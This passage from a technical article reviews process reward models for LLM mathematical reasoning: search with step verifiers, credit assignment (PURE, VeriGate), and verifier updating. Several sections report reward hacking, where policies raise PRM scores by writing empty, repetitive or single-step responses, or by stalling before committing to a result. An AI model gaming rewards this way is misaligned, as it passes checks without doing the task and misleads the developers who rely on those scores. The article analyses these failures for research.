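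Shape is less risky as a guide to editing solutions that have already passed an answer check. Liu, Zhang and Lei collected a model's correct solutions, cut the steps that didn't lead to the answer, and trained the model on what remained. On MATH problems, such steps then accounted for 10.0% of the model's reliance, compared with 16.8% when it was trained on the uncut solutions. Accuracy was 78.2% in both cases.

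## What happens when a model is optimised against a step-level verifier

A verifier that rarely errs on a fixed test can still do badly when a system uses its scores to choose among many answers. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 20% of the time. Another 1% of its answers are wrong but score above every correct one, and the verifier ranks the remaining wrong answers below the correct ones.

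Best-of-N returns an overrated answer whenever the sample contains one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.99^N. It returns a correct answer when the sample contains at least one correct answer and no overrated ones, which happens with probability 0.99^N − 0.79^N.

| Answers sampled (N) | Returns an overrated wrong answer | Returns a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 10 | 10% | 81% |
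| 100 | 63% | 37% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

Sampling more answers helps at first because the sample is more likely to include a correct one, but it eventually hurts because the sample is also more likely to include one that the verifier overrates. The decline would be less regular on real questions, since the share of overrated answers varies between questions and is zero for some.

Training a policy on the verifier's scores can do more damage than using them to select among its answers, because training changes which answers the policy writes. If each update doubled the odds of an answer the verifier overrates, seven updates would raise that answer's share of the policy's output from 1% to 56%.

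### Searching with a verifier at every step

Best-of-N uses the verifier only on finished answers. In beam search, the policy proposes several next steps for each partial solution, the verifier scores them, and the search keeps only the highest-scoring few before the policy continues. If the verifier scores the only promising partial solution too low, the search discards it permanently.

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared PRM-guided beam search with plain sampling, using two 7-billion-parameter policies. They measured coverage, the share of questions with at least one correct finished solution. With one solution per question, beam search beat plain sampling on GSM8K by more than 20 points. With 16 solutions it did worse than sampling, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points on GSM8K and nearly 30 on MATH.

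Coverage favours plain sampling, because separate attempts are more varied and coverage doesn't require picking the right one. However, the search did worse than plain sampling even though it generated eight candidates for every step it kept, and so produced roughly eight times as much text per finished solution.

The researchers traced the failures of searches that used a second kind of verifier, one that predicts eventual success. In 77% to 89% of them, the policy had produced a partial solution that could still reach the right answer, and the verifier had discarded it. (A partial solution counted if any of 4 or 16 completions succeeded, which is a generous test.)

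Search did worst on the hardest problems, where it should be most useful. With 32 solutions, the PRM's deficit for one policy was 11.6 points on the easiest MATH problems and 37.8 on the hardest. Leaving the hardest level out of the training data increased the success predictor's deficit on that level from 23.9 to 32.8 points, but the PRM's only from 37.8 to 39.1. The PRM did badly on the hardest problems even when its training data included similar ones.

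Coverage doesn't show how often a system returns the right answer. Fadeeva, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency*, measured that directly, with a 1.5-billion-parameter policy and Qwen's 7-billion-parameter mathematics PRM. The last column is the estimated computation per MATH question, in trillions of operations:

| Method | MATH | Olympiad-Bench | Science | Common sense | Logic puzzles | Average | Computation |
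|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 70.6% | 33.6% | 56.0% | 35.1% | 44.2% | 47.9% | 2 |
| Majority vote of 25 | 76.5% | 38.7% | 63.4% | 46.6% | 56.0% | 56.2% | 45 |
| Vote of 25, weighted by the PRM | 80.5% | 43.6% | 67.0% | 49.8% | 56.2% | 59.4% | 253 |
| Beam search, highest score wins | 77.4% | 38.5% | 44.8% | 31.1% | 38.0% | 46.0% | 339 |
| Beam search, then majority vote | 78.4% | 41.1% | 62.1% | 46.7% | 56.6% | 57.0% | 340 |
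| Their method | 81.1% | 45.0% | 70.3% | 54.5% | 64.5% | 63.1% | 290 |

Beam search did better than a single answer in mathematics but worse in the other three subjects, which fits the poor transfer of mathematics PRMs. Much of the loss came from returning the highest-scoring of the five finished solutions. When the same kind of search ended with a vote among the five instead, the average rose by 11 points, but the search still barely beat a plain majority vote that needed less than a seventh of the computation.

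Larger searches reduced accuracy outside the PRM's training domain. On samples of 100 problems, beam search began to lose accuracy at about three parallel paths in science and five on OlympiadBench, but it stayed competitive on MATH, the source of the problems in PRM800K.

Fadeeva and colleagues' own method relies less on the highest score. The policy generates one candidate step at a time, and the program accepts it with probability (V × Q)^α. V is the PRM's score for the step, Q is another model's estimate of the probability that the solution will succeed, and α controls how strongly these scores affect acceptance. At α = 10, a step with a combined score of 0.9 has a 35% chance of acceptance, and a step with 0.8 has an 11% chance. After five rejections, the program picks one of the five steps at random, with higher-scoring steps more likely to be chosen. It generates five solutions this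 way and takes a majority vote.

The method includes Q because a step that only restates the question is valid but makes no progress. Yet with V alone it averaged 61.8%, compared with 57.0% for beam search with the same PRM and final vote. Choosing steps partly at random therefore helped even when the step scores were no better.

The method still uses over six times as much computation as the majority vote in the table. With that much computation, a majority vote could use about 160 answers and might close some of the 6.9-point gap.

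### Policies the verifier has not seen

A verifier learns from solutions by particular policies, and another policy may make different mistakes. Training a single policy creates the same problem. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how a policy drifts during training away from the kind of text its evaluator learned to judge.

Most of the evidence on transfer between policies is indirect. Fadeeva and colleagues report that their method also had the highest average accuracy with policies from the Llama and Gemma families, but this result reflects the whole system's performance, not how well the PRM judges unfamiliar solutions. Researchers could test transfer directly by freezing a verifier and measuring its first-error F1 on solutions from successive stages of a policy's training. A simpler test could compare the verifier's F1 across the twelve models that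 wrote ProcessBench's solutions.

### Why DeepSeek-R1 did without step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek made the best-known decision against using PRMs. It trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the forerunner of its R1 reasoning model, with fixed rules that check the answer and the format. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's history, quotes DeepSeek as saying it avoided a learned reward model because one "may suffer from reward hacking" in large-scale training.

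DeepSeek tried PRMs early in the project and gave three reasons for dropping them: it is hard to define a step in general reasoning, it is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct, and a learned step reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and the PRM would need retraining. The disagreements over step boundaries and labels show that the first two difficulties are real, but one early attempt is not enough to show that reward hacking is inevitable.

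DeepSeek added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety in the last stage of R1's training but kept fixed rules for reasoning tasks, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated). The company's own paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that the policy exploited the helpfulness reward and got worse at complex reasoning. DeepSeek later trained DeepSeekMath-V2 with a learned verifier as the reward.

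### Adding up step scores or taking the lowest

Reinforcement learning normally credits each step with the sum of its own reward and all later ones. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Stop Summation* that this sum is the main reason policies exploit PRMs. Their method, PURE, credits a step with the lowest score from that point on, and gives no credit or blame to steps after the worst one.

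They illustrate the difference with a nine-step response from training. The first three steps plan the solution and the other six carry it out, with mistakes. The last column applies the strict minimum:

| Step | PRM score | Credit from the sum | Credit from the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, planning | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 |
| 2, planning | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 |
| 3, planning | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 |
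| 4, solving | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 |
| 5, solving | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 |
| 6, solving | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 |
| 7, solving | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 |
| 8, solving | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 9, solving | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 |

With the sum, training makes planning more likely and solving less likely, so the policy learns to plan and then stop. With the minimum, everything up to the worst step becomes less likely, much as when an answer check marks the whole solution wrong. (PURE uses a smoothed minimum, which spreads some of the blame over other low-scoring steps.)

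Summing step scores also favours long solutions. A solution with ten steps scored at 0.9 each and one wrong step at −0.7 totals 8.3, while a solution with three sound steps at 0.9 each totals 2.7. Ranking the two by their lowest step score, −0.7 against 0.9, puts the sound solution first.

Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three policies on about 8,000 MATH problems. With the sum, training collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the policy built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged about 30% on five benchmarks, well below the 39.5% it started with. The minimum worked much better:

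| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 38.6% | 39.5% | 33.5% |
| Answer check on every problem | 43.8% | 48.3% | 40.6% |
| PRM only, with the minimum | 45.6% | 49.3% | 40.3% |
| PRM, plus an answer check on a tenth of problems | 47.6% | 53.3% | 43.3% |

The PRM alone did about as well as checking every answer, and adding a few checked answers improved the results further. The 53.3% is less impressive than it looks, because 4.5 of its 5 points over the answer check come from one set of 40 competition problems, where the score rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. On the other two policies, combining the PRM with checked answers gained 3.8 and 2.7 points.

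Using the minimum delays exploitation but does not prevent it. Around update 270, the PRM's reward rose while the share of correct answers fell sharply, and this happened in every run that used the PRM alone. The policy had begun writing empty or irrelevant responses. The PRM reads from left to right and scores each step without knowing whether a solution will follow. The table uses the best version saved during each run, so it doesn't reflect the later decline.

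Checking answers on a tenth of the problems kept the main runs stable, but training still collapsed within five updates when Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the PRM's rewards. The policy had begun to write long, repetitive responses that passed the answer check.

### Scores that rise while accuracy does not

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on AIME problems, with a PRM as its only reward. The PRM's average score climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3% to 4%. The high scores for wrong solutions are evidence against the PRM, but the low accuracy alone isn't, because a policy this small might have solved few of these problems under any reward.

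As a useful check, *VeriGate* scores the trained policy's solutions with a second PRM. A policy trained on the combined step scores of Qwen's PRM had mostly learned to score well with that particular PRM. Its solutions averaged 0.51 from Qwen's PRM but only 0.03 from Math-Shepherd's, and fewer than 2% of its answers were right.

Removing one exploit can lead to another. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* reports that policies exploited both a supervised PRM and one trained without labels, though they exploited the unsupervised PRM much later. In a further experiment, the policy stopped giving trivial responses but then put its entire solution into one long step, which leaves a step-level verifier with no separate steps to judge.

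The problem also occurs outside mathematics. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a model learns to edit video with software tools, and a judge rewards each turn for good habits such as inspecting the footage. After update 30, these rewards kept rising while the reward for the finished result fell. The model went on gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. (Rewards that a program computes can fail too, as when accuracy collapsed after Kansal and Jha combined all of theirs.)

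One response is to train PRMs to make fewer of the mistakes that policies exploit. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) describes a method that trains a PRM to rank correct steps above plausible wrong ones. On PRMBench, the method cut the share of faulty steps that the PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, which still leaves many errors for a policy to exploit. The paper also reports that the method improved search and training.

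### Using step rewards only when the answer check gives no signal

Another approach limits when the PRM influences training. The answer check gives no training signal when every attempt at a question is wrong. If a policy solves a problem 5% of the time, eight attempts all fail with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%. For one 1.5-billion-parameter policy, every attempt failed on 45.6% of MATH problems before training and 39.9% after one pass through the data.

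*VeriGate*, from May 2026, uses the answer check alone when some attempts are right and others wrong. It uses the PRM only when all attempts fail. In that case, it adds up the PRM's scores from each step to the end and compares each sum with the average over every step of every attempt.

These are averages over six mathematics benchmarks for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, calculated from the paper's results:

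| Reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answer check, standard method | 24.8% |
| Answer check, corrected method (Dr. GRPO) | 26.6% |
| PRM scores multiplied, no answer check | 10.0% |
| PRM scores multiplied, only when all attempts fail | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step rewards, no answer check | 21.7% |
| VeriGate | 27.8% |

The paper's headline gain of about 20% is an average of relative improvements. VeriGate improved on the standard method by 3.0 percentage points, and by 1.6 with a 7-billion-parameter policy. With the smaller policy, it improved on Dr. GRPO, which also uses only the answer check, by 1.2 points.

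Restricting the PRM mattered more than how VeriGate calculates step rewards. With a simple product of scores, the restriction raised the result from 10.0% to 26.7%, close to that of the full method. VeriGate also uses the kind of sum that Cheng and colleagues blame for collapse, and it did much worse when that sum was its only reward.

There is some evidence that the PRM provides useful information where the answer check can't. When the researchers trained only on 2,969 MATH problems that the policy had failed on every attempt, the six-benchmark average was 14.9% with the answer check and 24.7% with VeriGate.

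The argument that VeriGate resists exploitation is weaker. The paper proves that its training signal doesn't change if every sum for a question shifts or grows by the same amount. But a stylistic trick is more likely to raise the score of every step, which raises the sum more for attempts with more steps. If one attempt has two steps scored 0.5 each and another has four scored 0.25 each, both sums are 1.0. A trick that adds 0.4 to every step raises the sums to 1.8 and 2.6, so the longer attempt now looks better. The paper's training curves show PRM scores rising less under VeriGate, but they come from hard problems on which accuracy stayed near zero for every method.

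### Updating the verifier along with the policy

Developers can also keep training the verifier on the policy's latest answers, as PRIME does with its implicit PRM. *Cooper* (2025) compares a fixed reward model with one updated alongside the policy. With the fixed model, accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 58% to below 52% around update 120, while the training reward jumped to nearly 1. With the updated model, the reward stayed around 0.5 and accuracy ended at 58.05%, the highest of the methods compared. Cooper's reward model seems to score whole answers, so the result is stronger evidence for updating reward models in general than for step rewards.

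Updating the verifier along with the policy requires a source of truth outside both, such as PRIME's answer check. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* warns that without one, the two may settle on a form of exploitation that is harder to detect.

### Gains at equal compute

The gains over outcome rewards are mostly small, and the main comparisons don't hold computation equal. PURE and VeriGate compare runs by number of training updates, and VeriGate doesn't count the computation the PRM uses. In the video-editing study, fading out the step rewards between updates 20 and 30 gave an average score of 0.568, against 0.559 for outcome rewards alone.

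Running a PRM can slow training substantially. In *PRPO* (2026), another method that combines the two kinds of reward, running a 7-billion-parameter PRM on eight GPUs raised the time per update from 46.8 to 80.8 seconds, so a run with outcome rewards alone could make 1.7 times as many updates in the same time.

PURE matched the accuracy of the answer check in about 30% as many updates. If each update also took 1.7 times as long, PURE would need roughly half the time. The saving in total computation would be smaller, because the PRM uses extra hardware and has to be trained first. The two papers use different systems, so this estimate only suggests that PURE could still be faster in a fair comparison. It doesn't show that PURE would end up more accurate with the same budget.

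### What developers report using

In their 2026 survey, Yang and colleagues attribute the recent progress of reasoning models mainly to outcomes that a program can check. They describe learned scores as proxies for the real goal. At least one developer besides DeepSeek has also avoided learned rewards, though for a different reason. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained entirely on tasks with programmatic checks, so that noise from a learned reward model could not dominate the training signal.

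The Chinese company MiniMax may be an exception. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes training on long tasks in real software environments, with rewards that depend on what the model produces. MiniMax's *Forge*, the company's account of the system behind its M2.5 model, mentions a "composite reward design", and outside commentary says this includes rewards for the quality of intermediate work. These descriptions don't establish whether a trained step-level verifier supplies those rewards.

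None of these accounts shows what OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use to train their leading models, so the published cases don't settle whether learned step rewards are rare in frontier models.
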